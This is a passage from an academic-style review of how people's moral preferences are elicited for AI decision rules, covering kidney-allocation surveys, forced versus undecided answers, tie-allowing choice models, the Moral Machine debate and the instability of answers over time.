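Chang and colleagues propose that people choosing one person think less about diversity in the first place. When asked how far they had considered diversity, on a scale from 1 to 7, people making one choice averaged 3.32 and people making several averaged 4.03. Their explanation differs from the theorem's, in which the person considers every background rule and the evidence cancels out. A researcher who fitted a model to single choices would underestimate the priority under either explanation, but drawing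 people's attention to it would help only if Chang and colleagues are right.

The results also bear on both objections. Since most of the candidates were men, someone who wanted a mixed team could have guessed that the other jobs would mostly go to men, and chosen the woman. Few did so in the first experiment, which suggests that people don't reliably fill in the background for themselves. (The women in that experiment had only a moderate amount of experience, so some participants may simply have preferred another candidate.)

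In a supplementary experiment, the researchers told participants what share of the organisation's employees were women. When that share was 48 per cent, people making several choices still picked more women than people making one choice. When it was 19 per cent, the difference was no longer significant. Giving people an overall figure can evidently make them consider it in a single choice, at least when the figure shows an obvious imbalance.

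None of this measures how much people care about a rule's overall pattern. Participants were choosing colleagues or authors, and making five choices on one screen is very different from deciding how an automated rule should treat thousands of cases. It is also unclear which answers better reflect what participants want. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people who choose a whole team sincerely want a mixed group, think mixed teams perform better, or worry about appearing prejudiced.

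Findings on medical decisions are less consistent. In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that physicians and lay people often decided differently for an individual patient than for a group of comparable patients. In one scenario, students who considered one woman with a blood condition recommended a risky treatment more often than students who considered many such women.

Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000), in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, returned to that scenario with 1,013 prospective jurors. They varied whether the question was about one patient or a group, whether the risks were given as probabilities or frequencies, and how the possible answers were worded. None of these significantly changed how strongly people recommended the treatment. When the researchers counted only whether people recommended it, the revised wording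 led more people to recommend treatment for the group than for the individual, the opposite of the earlier finding. They concluded that the reported differences are not robust.

That conclusion is compatible with the hiring results. If a treatment is worth its risks for one patient, treating a thousand similar patients doesn't obviously make it less worthwhile for any of them. A person who judges it by adding up each patient's benefits and harms has a separable priority, and should give the same answer about one patient as about a group. A team's mix, by contrast, is a property that no single member has. The medical studies are therefore a poor test of whether people hold inseparable priorities, since they were about giving everyone the same treatment, not about how to divide something among people.

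### The same problem in elections and reward functions

Researchers who study committee elections have long known about a similar problem. They call a voter's preferences separable if the voter's opinion of one candidate doesn't depend on who else is elected. Flanigan and Si cite work by Lang and Xia (2016), among others, on what goes wrong when preferences aren't separable.

Suppose a committee has two seats, with a northern and a southern candidate for each, and all three voters want one member from each region. They vote on both seats at the same time, so they have to guess who will win one seat when voting on the other. If two voters expect a southerner to win the first seat and so choose the northerner for the second, and two expect a southerner to win the second and so choose the northerner for the first, the committee ends up with two northerners, which nobody wanted. Announcing the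 result for the first seat before the vote on the second would avoid this, just as telling participants who has received the other good makes a local comparison easier to answer.

The failure in elections happens partly because voters can't coordinate. A survey participant has nobody to coordinate with, but still can't make two answers depend on each other when the researcher asks for them separately.

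A related limit appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that earn the most reward. The agent's policy is a decision rule that gives an action for each possible state. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, not on earlier choices, so it resembles a local score. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that no Markov reward can express certain orderings of policies.

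The example with two goods shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent always hands out the first good and then the second, and its total reward is the sum of a reward for each decision. By the same addition as before, the two policies that share the goods must have the same combined reward as the two that don't, so no choice of rewards can rank both sharing policies above both of the others. The designer knows what the agent should do but can't express it through these rewards, so the difficulty isn't only in asking people the right questions. If the agent's state also recorded who had received the first good, rewarding the agent for giving the second to the other recipient would be enough to make it share.

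## People who cannot decide: forced answers and an undecided option

Someone whose priorities are all perfectly separable may still be conflicted or indifferent about a local comparison, and a forced comparison makes them pick an option anyway. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how the answers change when people can say they are undecided.

Their participants all answered the same 15 questions, each a choice between two hypothetical kidney patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could flip a coin to decide who got the kidney, and another group of 60 had to pick a patient. In every question, both groups gave more votes to the same patient, whom we call the majority patient. The group that had to pick cast 751 votes for the majority patients and 149 for the minority patients. The group with the coin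 flip cast 581 and 74, and chose the coin 275 times.

A researcher who collects coin flips has two obvious ways to deal with them.

| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced group | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin-flip group, dropping the flips | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin-flip group, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Neither dropping the coin flips nor splitting them evenly reproduces the forced result. Dropping them would work if the people who wanted to flip, once forced, divided in the same way as those who had made a choice, and splitting them would work if those people picked at random. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions statistically, though their test treats one person's 15 answers as independent, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. About 71 per cent of the flips would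 have to go to the majority patient to match the forced group's 83 per cent, so people who would rather flip a coin seem to lean the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

The problem is bigger for individual questions than the totals suggest. In the question with the most coin flips, 35 of the 62 participants who could flip a coin did so, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. In the forced group, 54 of 60 chose the same patient as those 22. In another question, the forced group split 42 to 18, but only 9 of the 62 flipped a coin, and 40 chose the patient that most of the forced group had chosen. Someone who saw only the forced answers would conclude that people felt more strongly about the first question than the second.

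When people are forced to choose, a slight preference that everyone shares produces a lopsided vote. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Across their studies, participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most participants who could flip a coin did so. A rule learned from the forced answers would always favor the patient who drank less.

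Choosing a coin flip isn't quite the same as being undecided. Some participants may have been sure that a lottery was the fairest way to choose between two people who both need a kidney. Others may have wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision. The first group would want the rule itself to flip a coin, while the second might be happy for a doctor to decide.

### Several reasons for not choosing

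In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared mathematical models of when people choose to flip a coin. Each participant answered 40 random comparisons. The researchers fitted each model to half of a participant's answers and tested it on the other half. They excluded 26 of the 132 participants in the coin-flip group who never flipped, leaving 106.

| When the model predicts a coin flip | Participants it fitted best | Typical probability it gave to the actual answer |
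|---|---|---|
| The patients are about equally good | 29 | 43% |
| Both patients are attractive candidates | 22 | 44% |
| One patient is much better than the other | 11 | 41% |
| Neither patient is an attractive candidate | 8 | 41% |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 | 39% |
| *Standard score-based model* | 5 | 41% |
| *Neural network* | 30 | 32% |
| *Random answers* | 1 | 33% |

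No model was clearly best. The usual assumption in preference modelling, that people are undecided only when the options are about equally good, gave the best predictions for 29 of the 106 participants. The neural network was best for 30 but did worse than guessing for the typical participant, probably because 20 answers are too few to train it. The other models' probabilities are so close that, with only 20 test answers per person, chance must have determined which model came first for some participants. That may be why the third model came first for 11 people, despite its odd assumption that people flip a coin because one patient is much better.

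The two models based on the difference between the patients also predicted the forced group's answers better than the standard model did. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that indecision shapes people's answers even when they can't express it. But the better predictions may simply come from how the two models scale the patients' scores. The researchers capped the size of the weights, and these models' formulas double the gap between the scores, so they can represent more consistent answers under the same cap. The two models based on how attractive the patients are as choices do not double the gap, and they did no better than the standard model.

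Flanigan and Si build on several of these ideas. Their version of indifference is close to the model in which neither patient is attractive, and their version of conflict combines the first two rows of the table. The fifth row resembles their version of conflict but is much stricter. It predicts a coin flip whenever each patient has some advantage, whereas in Flanigan and Si's model a person can still decide if one patient's advantages are big enough.

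They also looked for indecision in the transcripts of the kidney interview study mentioned at the start, in which 20 participants each talked through three comparisons. They coded the transcripts by hand and with a language model for five signs:

- saying that the choice was hard
- changing their mind mid-sentence
- going back and forth between the patients
- hedging at length
- expressing discomfort at having to choose

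Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight did so in at least two of their three comparisons. One participant had to choose between two patients. The first had a dependent and would live 10 more years, and the second had no dependents and would live 20. The participant worried about whether a child would lose a parent and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

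That remark fits the definition of conflict well. The overall count is weaker evidence because the signs of hedging include phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they have mostly decided. Twelve of the 20 participants showed signs of indecision in at most one comparison.

### When people want an option that isn't there

Some people who struggle with a forced comparison know what they want, but it isn't one of the options. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made this objection to the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how such cars should be programmed, one characteristic at a time. About half the questionnaires offered only two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others added a third answer, to treat the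 lives of both groups equally.

When people had to choose between two answers, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but when equal treatment was available as a third answer, 97.9 per cent chose it. The forced answers closely matched the worldwide pattern in the Moral Machine data, so the difference doesn't seem to come from an unusual sample.

*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), by the researchers behind the Moral Machine, argues that the wording favoured the third answer. The first two answers mention killing and the third does not. An equally accurate third answer would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study with a more neutral answer, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27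 percentage points on half of the questions, though the second study also used a different kind of sample. Even so, 92.6 per cent wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7 per cent wanted them to ignore social status. A small majority (53.1 per cent) now preferred to spare people who crossed the road legally over those who crossed illegally.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after judging their 13 dilemmas. There was a slider for each of nine characteristics, and the midpoint meant that the characteristic should make no difference. The settings from 585,531 people confirmed the strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who cross legally. For gender and fitness, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was the midpoint. The results clearly differed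 only for social status, where people tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose the midpoint on the slider.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. When gender is the only difference between two groups, a slight preference is enough to produce a vote of 87.7 per cent, just as one drink a week was enough in the kidney study. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, gender was one of several characteristics that varied, and the preference based on it was weak. Varying many features at once therefore gives some protection against this distortion. It didn't prevent the distortion on social status, though, and a car that followed the learned weights would discriminate in a way that people reject when asked directly.

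The two sets of results still differ on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while most of the slider settings favoured the young. The slider results may understate support for equality, because each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers. But the pattern was similar among visitors who had moved the age slider.

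Equal treatment is also an inseparable priority, so it is hard to express in an answer about a single crash. In their third study, Bigman and Gray avoided this problem by having 993 people compare rules instead. Participants chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered people's age, gender and status. Nearly 90 per cent chose the first car.

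### What forced answers cost in a simulation

How much damage forced answers do depends on how undecided people choose when they have to. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people, each with a different set of weights on five features. These people answered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes when they had a clear preference. When they were conflicted or indifferent, with both thresholds set to 0.25, they chose in one of three ways. A program that assumed the Bradley-Terry model for every answer then learned weights from the answers and used them to choose among five candidates.

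| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important feature on which the candidates differed | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates in a typical case. The worst-case loss is the most the learned rule could lose in any single case, as a share of the largest possible gap, averaged over the 40 people.

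An example with two features shows how the two columns can differ so much. Suppose a participant's true weights are 0.7 for life years and 0.3 for dependents, but the program learns 0.6 and 0.4. Earlier we saw that these weights disagree on only about 6 per cent of random pairs. When they disagree, the patients are usually almost tied, so by the participant's true weights it hardly matters who gets the kidney. Averaged over random pairs, the loss is less than 1 per cent of the typical gap.

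Suppose one patient is at (0.66, 0), with many life years to gain but no dependents, and another is at (0, 1), with the opposite strengths. The learned weights narrowly favour the second patient, by 0.40 to 0.396, but the true weights clearly favour the first, by 0.46 to 0.30. Choosing the second patient therefore loses 0.16, or 16 per cent of the largest possible gap. The simulation assumes that patients' features are random, which makes such cases rare. The average loss would be higher if many of the real patients on a waiting list had opposite strengths.

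The direction of the error matters as well as its size. People who went by their most important feature made the program give that feature too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. The mistakes still favoured candidates who were strong on something the person cared about, which limited the worst case to 17 per cent. Coin flips distorted the weights in no particular direction, so the worst mistakes could be larger even though the average was smaller. Picking the candidate most like oneself pulled the weights towards the person's own characteristics, which may have little to do with their values. This did the most harm both on average and in the worst case.

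The errors in the weights totalled 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum, which is a problem for a designer who wants to publish the weights as a statement of what people value. The worst-case losses matter to any patient who is one of the rare cases.

Flanigan and Si don't claim to know which method people use, and different people probably use different ones. The kidney votes suggest that mental coin flips aren't the main method. If they were, splitting the real coin flips equally would have reproduced the forced result.

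### Models that allow ties

Statisticians have known how to include a third answer since the 1960s. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a strength, π, which is e raised to the power of its score. It puts the chance of choosing A over B at π_A/(π_A + π_B). Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 adds a threshold that the difference between the options must exceed before a judge notices it. As *The Rao-Kupper Model* (2023) sets out, the probabilities become

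P(A) = π_A/(π_A + θπ_B), and

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π_Aπ_B / ((π_A + θπ_B)(π_B + θπ_A)).

If θ is 1, ties never happen and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. A larger θ means judges need a bigger difference between the options before they choose one.

Davidson's model of 1970 is simpler. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the square root of the two other probabilities multiplied together. In the notation of *Paired comparisons with ties*, this is

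P(tie) = ν√(P(A) × P(B)),

where a larger ν means more ties. The odds of A against B, leaving ties aside, stay at π_A to π_B.

Suppose A is twice as strong as B, and we choose θ and ν so that each model predicts ties 30 per cent of the time.

| Model | A | B | Tie | A's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 67% | 33% | – | 67% |
| Rao-Kupper (θ = 2) | 50% | 20% | 30% | 71% |
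| Davidson (ν = 0.91) | 47% | 23% | 30% | 67% |

The last column shows the effect of discarding ties. Under Davidson's model, this loses data but leaves the odds correct, while under Rao and Kupper's model it also exaggerates A's lead. The kidney study looks more like the Rao-Kupper case, since dropping the coin flips raised the majority share from 83 to 89 per cent. A Rao-Kupper model in which the majority patient is five times as strong and θ is 3 predicts 62 per cent of votes for the majority patient, 6 per cent for the minority patient and 31 per cent for the coin. The actual figures were 62, 8 and 30 per cent.

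The fit is good for the totals but not for individual questions. Both models predict the most ties when the options are equally strong, so a question that split the forced group 54 to 6 should have produced fewer coin flips than one that split it 42 to 18. Instead, the first question produced 35 coin flips and the second produced 9. Part of the reason may be that the forced vote mixes people who disagree with people who can't decide. But we would also expect this result if people flip a coin when little is at stake.

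Neither model can represent that, because both depend only on the gap between the two options. This is reasonable if a tie means that the judge can't tell the options apart, which is how *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) interprets the threshold. That reading suits the examples in Agresti (1992), such as wine-tasters comparing brands of chardonnay or fashion designers judging which of two fabrics is softer. But the participant who wouldn't sleep well could tell the two patients apart. Flanigan and Si's model can represent this kind of answer because it tracks the total evidence as well as the difference.

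### Learning from undecided answers

Flanigan and Si ran a second simulation to test whether a program could use "undecided" answers. The program could ask each simulated person 100 questions, and the researchers compared three main conditions. The first was the one described earlier, in which people always answer forced comparisons exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which is the best case for a forced survey. In the other two, people could answer "undecided". The program discarded those answers in the second condition and used them in the third.

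With both thresholds at 0.4, a person is in conflict unless one side has more than twice as much evidence as the other. The results at that setting were:

| | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Undecided answers discarded | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| Undecided answers used | 0.014 | 0.03% |

When the program used the undecided answers, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A volunteer could realistically answer that many, but 100 is a lot to ask. Surprisingly, the program did better with undecided answers than with the ideal forced answers, which contained no distortion to correct. The extra accuracy must come from information in the undecided answers themselves.

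The two kidney patients from earlier show where that information comes from. Patient A leads by 0.4 in life years and patient B by 0.7 in dependents, and w is again the weight on life years. If people answered without any noise, a forced answer of "A" would tell the researcher that w is above 0.64, and "B" that it is below. With a conflict threshold of 0.25, there are three possibilities:

- "A" means that w is above 0.74.
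- "Undecided" means that w is between 0.51 and 0.74.
- "B" means that w is below 0.51.

An answer of "undecided" limits w from both sides and leaves a range of 0.23, compared with 0.36 after a forced answer of "A" and 0.64 after a forced "B". Offering the undecided option also makes the decisive answers more informative, since a participant who chose A when they could have said "undecided" must put quite a lot of weight on life years.

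Discarding the undecided answers wastes this information and biases the estimate from the rest. In the earlier example with noise, a person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 chose A 37 per cent of the time and B 13 per cent. Without the undecided answers, A's share is 74 per cent, but under the Bradley-Terry model it should be 67 per cent for those weights. Asking more questions won't remove that bias. The program that discarded undecided answers also kept asking about pairs the person couldn't decide on, so many of its 100 questions produced no usable answer. With both thresholds at 0.6, its error in the weights was still 0.62 after 100 questions, compared with 0.012 for the program that used every answer.

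Having undecided people say whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference, because the patients' features usually make this clear. For patients A and B, the total evidence is at least 0.4 whatever the weights are, so with both thresholds at 0.25, an undecided answer can only mean conflict. If two patients differ only by 0.1 in life years, the total can't exceed 0.1, so an undecided answer can only mean indifference.

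It may still be worth recording whether a participant is indifferent or conflicted, for other reasons. If a participant is indifferent between two outputs, the designer can choose the one that other people prefer without making the result worse in that participant's view. If the participant is conflicted, either choice gives up something they care about, and they might want a person to look at the case. Flanigan and Si prove that when all the priorities are perfectly separable, people feel the same way about a question as they do about any two whole rules that differ only in that case, so an undecided answer gives the designer information about the rules as well as the patients.

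An undecided option doesn't settle what the decision rule should do, because the rule must give an output even in cases where the participant couldn't decide. A rule that uses the learned weights will always pick someone, unless the designer also allows a lottery or a referral to a doctor as an output.

### How far to trust the result

The simulation favors undecided answers, partly because the simulated people follow the same model that the program uses to interpret their answers. Flanigan and Si relaxed some of these assumptions. The program learned almost as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds, and it did just as well when it wasn't given the exact form of the noise. With both thresholds at 0.8, however, undecided answers were so common that the ideal forced answers performed better.

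The model still assumes that noise never affects whether a person reports indifference. People in the model report it if and only if the total evidence is below the threshold, so each report gives the program an exact fact about the weights. Real people would sometimes say "I don't mind" about a pair just above the threshold and choose a patient in a pair just below it, so the gain in speed would probably be smaller.

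The program also chose its questions, and when people could answer "undecided", it looked for a mixture of pairs they could and couldn't decide. Many surveys instead use a fixed or random list of questions, which Flanigan and Si caution may produce fewer useful undecided answers.

They also note that people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking. This would do more harm in their method than in one that discards such answers. Suppose a participant's true weight on life years is 0.9, but they are tired and click "undecided" for patients A and B. The program then estimates that the weight is probably between 0.51 and 0.74, and each further careless click moves the estimate towards weights at which the person really would be undecided.

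In the kidney study, the number of coin flips ranged from 7 to 35 out of 62 depending on the question, so participants weren't just clicking the same button throughout. In the second study, about a fifth of participants never flipped a coin.

Health researchers have more experience with a third answer, because their choice surveys often let people turn down both options. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes (*The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, 2014). Each patient answered nine questions with an option to join neither programme and the same nine without it. More than a fifth opted out every time they could, and a similar share never did.

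Many of those who always opted out may simply not have wanted to join a lifestyle programme, which is a clear preference rather than laziness. But two other results are harder to explain that way. Patients opted out more often if the questions with that option came first, although the programmes were the same. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that starting with the forced questions taught people how to make the comparison. Less educated patients also opted out more, perhaps because they found the questions harder, though cost could be another reason.

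The opt-out had little effect on the results. The relative importance of the programmes' features was about the same with and without it, though estimates of how much people would pay for one feature, the exercise schedule, differed significantly. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* (2023) surveyed donors and found no significant differences between forced and unforced answers. So even when people opt out often, the priorities estimated from their remaining answers can stay much the same.

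This evidence carries over only partly to kidney allocation. In both settings, people can be tempted to skip a difficult question. But someone who opts out of both programmes is comparing each of them with doing nothing, and as *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* (2021) notes, that answer gives no information about how they trade one feature against another. When someone can't choose between two patients, the answer is useful because they are comparing the patients with each other.

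The usual remedy in health surveys is a *dual-response* design, in which participants first make a forced choice and then say whether they would opt out if they could. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* (2022), a review of surveys about screening, strongly recommends this design because people have to weigh the options before they can decline them. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* (2025) used it for the same reason.

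A kidney survey could do something similar by asking which patient should get the kidney and then whether the participant has a clear preference, doesn't mind or feels torn. Participants would no longer save any effort by saying "undecided", and the researcher could still compare the forced answers with those of earlier studies. But participants who find it wrong to choose between two patients would have to choose every time before they could object.

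## Answers that change over time and shortcuts in judgement

A participant who picks one patient without hesitation may pick the other a week later. A survey that asks each question once can't detect such changes, and a researcher who fits a single set of weights to the answers assumes that they don't happen. The researcher also assumes that people weigh features roughly as the fitted model does. Researchers have tested both assumptions on kidney allocation by repeating questions and asking people to explain their choices.

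### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They ran two studies, one with 15 participants and fairly simple cases, and one with 40 participants and more complicated cases. Participants almost always gave the same answers to the easy questions, but they changed their answers to controversial questions 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. The spread around those averages was 14 to 15 percentage points, so some people hardly ever changed their answers and others changed them often.

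These percentages look small because they count how often an answer differs from the participant's own most common answer. If someone picks their usual patient 85 per cent of the time, any two of their answers to the same question have a 26 per cent chance of differing. Even someone who answered by tossing a coin in all ten sessions would differ from their most common answer only about 38 per cent of the time, because whichever patient came up more often would count as their usual choice.

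Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with far more people. Of the 1,227 participants who passed every attention check, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who dropped out. Participants answered six questions twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. In the two easiest questions, seven of the eight features favoured one patient, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

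*Response stability* is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated question that match their most common answer. On average, participants gave a different answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs.

This measure ignores the order of the answers. A participant who chooses patient A the first four times and patient B the next six may have changed their mind once, for a good reason. Their response stability is still only 60 per cent, about the same as the average of 62 per cent for someone who answers by tossing a coin.

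*Model stability* compares the models fitted to different sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each session's 60 answers, used each model to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. The earlier weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), which disagree on about 6 per cent of random pairs, would have a stability of 0.88.

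Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). This correlation is still better evidence of change than the level of agreement. Sixty answers can't determine eight weights precisely, so two sessions would produce somewhat different models even if the participant's views stayed the same.

### How much instability hurts prediction

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure. This classed 147 people as stable on both and 153 as unstable on both. When they fitted a neural version of the Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. They also trained GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's pooled answers. Its gap was 5 points, but it made more errors for every group.

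Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random switching. But random switching alone would make a model equally inaccurate next week and next month. For the unstable group, errors increased with time from the session that supplied the training data. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four sessions the researchers tried as training data, which suggests that some people's views shifted.

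People with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, mainly by giving more weight to the one they already considered most important. Those who were unstable on both measures kept using many features but changed how much each one counted. A smaller group of 55 people often changed their answers, but the models fitted to their sessions stayed much the same. They took longer to answer than the group unstable on both measures.

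### The shortcuts people describe

The 20 interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* give some idea of how people reach their answers. Ten participants used a threshold or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a constant weight can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average.

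Participants also simplified the comparison. Several ignored a feature if the two patients were close on it. Some then chose a patient using only the most important remaining feature, while others gave each patient points and added them up. For two participants, child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

A participant who ignores small differences can give answers that no set of scores fits. For example, they might look first at life years gained, and consider dependents only if the patients' gains differ by less than five years.

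| Patient | Life years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

The participant chooses A over B and B over C, because in both pairs the life years are close and the first patient has more dependents. But C would gain six more life years than A, so the participant chooses C over A. Even if the participant always gave these three answers, a score-based model would have to treat at least one as a mistake.

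Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependents should count. Another had said working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six participants lacked confidence in their decisions, and some said they might decide differently with more information.

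The interviewers chose two of the three comparisons because many of Boerstler and colleagues' participants had changed their answers to them, so the interviews probably overstate how much people struggle with an average pair. The interviews also give some support to a weighted sum as a model of how people decide. When the interviewees saw five descriptions of ways to decide, many said that weighing up the features came closest to what they had done. They could say which features mattered more, but couldn't give exact weights.

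### Models that allow for shortcuts

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* proposes a model with two stages. A person first edits each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "some" or "none", and then combines the edited features to choose a patient. The researchers derive a version of this model from four conditions on people's choices:

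- Swapping the positions of the two patients makes no difference.
- The chances of choosing A over B and B over C determine the chance of choosing A over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another possible patient against whom the person would choose the first with exactly that probability.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

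If the second condition also holds smoothly, without jumps, the choices must follow the formula

P(A over B) = h(the sum over all features i of [gᵢ(A's value) − gᵢ(B's value)]).

Here h turns a difference into a probability, as before, and each g is a curve that turns a feature's value into points. If every curve is a straight line and h is the logistic function, this is the linear Bradley-Terry model. A curve that jumps at one dependent and then stays flat represents someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents. The researchers also relax the fourth condition so that one feature can change another's curve. For example, dependents might count only for young patients.

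To test whether their method could recover shortcuts, the researchers simulated people who used them. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more life years, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who had waited more than six years. Suppose A would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited three years, while B would gain 8 years, has one dependent and has waited five. A leads by two points to one. With the random noise the researchers added, this person would choose A about 84 per cent of the time. If B had waited seven years instead of five, the patients would be tied, and they would still be tied if B had waited nine.

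The fitted curves showed the jumps at one dependent and six years. They predicted 76 per cent of this simulated person's choices, compared with 74 per cent for logistic regression and 68 per cent for a decision tree. Across all five simulated people, the new model averaged 89 per cent accuracy and logistic regression averaged 85 per cent.

With real participants, the new model was barely more accurate than logistic regression. Its accuracy was 90 per cent in both studies, compared with 90 and 89 per cent for logistic regression. Its advantage is a fuller description of how someone decides. For one participant, the curves showed that having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and that life years mattered only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns, yet its accuracy for that participant was 2 points lower, which is less than the usual variation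 between repeated tests.

A participant could look at such curves and say one of the shortcuts was a mistake. If a shortcut comes from fatigue or from how a question was framed, the researchers suggest replacing it with a rule the person chooses. They have not yet tested whether people understand the curves.

The fitted model edits each patient's features separately, so it can't ignore a feature just because two patients are close on it. It is still a score-based choice model, so it doesn't help recover a priority about the whole rule. The circle of choices between A, B and C also breaks the second condition.

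### Choosing questions for someone who changes

Outdated answers can do more harm when a program uses them to choose its next questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared random questions with two active methods, including BALD, in simulations of up to 50 questions. The simulated people changed the weights they gave to features once, partway through. Some began using only a single feature, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and some switched to completely new weights.

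BALD adapted fairly well when there were few features. With five features, if people narrowed their attention after ten questions to the feature they already weighted most, BALD overtook random questioning within about ten more questions. With ten features and the same kind of change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. Their early questions had been about details of a view that the person no longer held.

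The active methods also lost much of their advantage when the model was badly wrong. The model was badly wrong when people decided using a short series of if-then rules, when the importance of one feature often depended on another, or when people used features that the survey left out.

In simulations, whether active methods beat random questions depended on the kind of randomness in people's answers. In one simulation, people scored both patients with fixed weights and then made a random error when comparing the scores. BALD beat random questions even when these errors were large. In the other, people drew slightly different weights for every question, and the active methods did about as well as random questions in almost every setting. A researcher who knows only that 15 per cent of answers change can't tell which kind of randomness caused the changes.

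If a researcher expects people's views to settle during the survey, the program can ignore the first few answers or give recent ones more weight. Both remedies depend on knowing in advance how people's views change. Including some random and repeated questions would be safer, since they remain useful whatever the reason for inconsistent answers.

### Telling the explanations apart

"Inconsistent" can mean that someone answers the same question differently on different days, or that their answers don't fit together under the model. A shortcut the model can't represent explains only the second kind of inconsistency, because someone who always uses the shortcut gives the same answer to the same question every time. Flanigan and Si offer inseparable priorities as another explanation for the second kind. Such priorities could also make people change their answers, if they imagine different background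 rules on different days.

| Explanation | What repeated questions would show | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Answers switch back and forth, as often within a session as between sessions | See whether prediction errors stay level over time |
| Learning | Answers change in one direction and stay changed | Ask whether the person prefers the later answer, and why |
| Difficulty | Answers switch most when there are strong reasons on both sides | Offer an "undecided" option and see whether people use it for these questions |
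| A shortcut the model lacks | Answers stay the same, but the model keeps getting the same kinds of question wrong | Fit a more flexible model |
| A priority about the whole rule | Answers may change with what the person assumes about other cases | State the background rule, then reverse it |

Noise and difficulty are the hardest to separate. Keswani and colleagues argue that changed answers are more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on difficult questions, when they used more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. But the researchers measured difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were, and a score-based model in which answers change only because of noise also predicts the most switching when scores are close.

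A better test would raise both scores while keeping the gap between them the same. Suppose the evidence for the two patients is 0.3 and 0.1 in one question, and 0.6 and 0.4 in a second. The gap is 0.2 both times, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts equal amounts of switching. In Flanigan and Si's model, with both thresholds at 0.25, the person has a clear preference in the first question and is in conflict in the second. More switching on the second question would be evidence of difficulty beyond ordinary noise.

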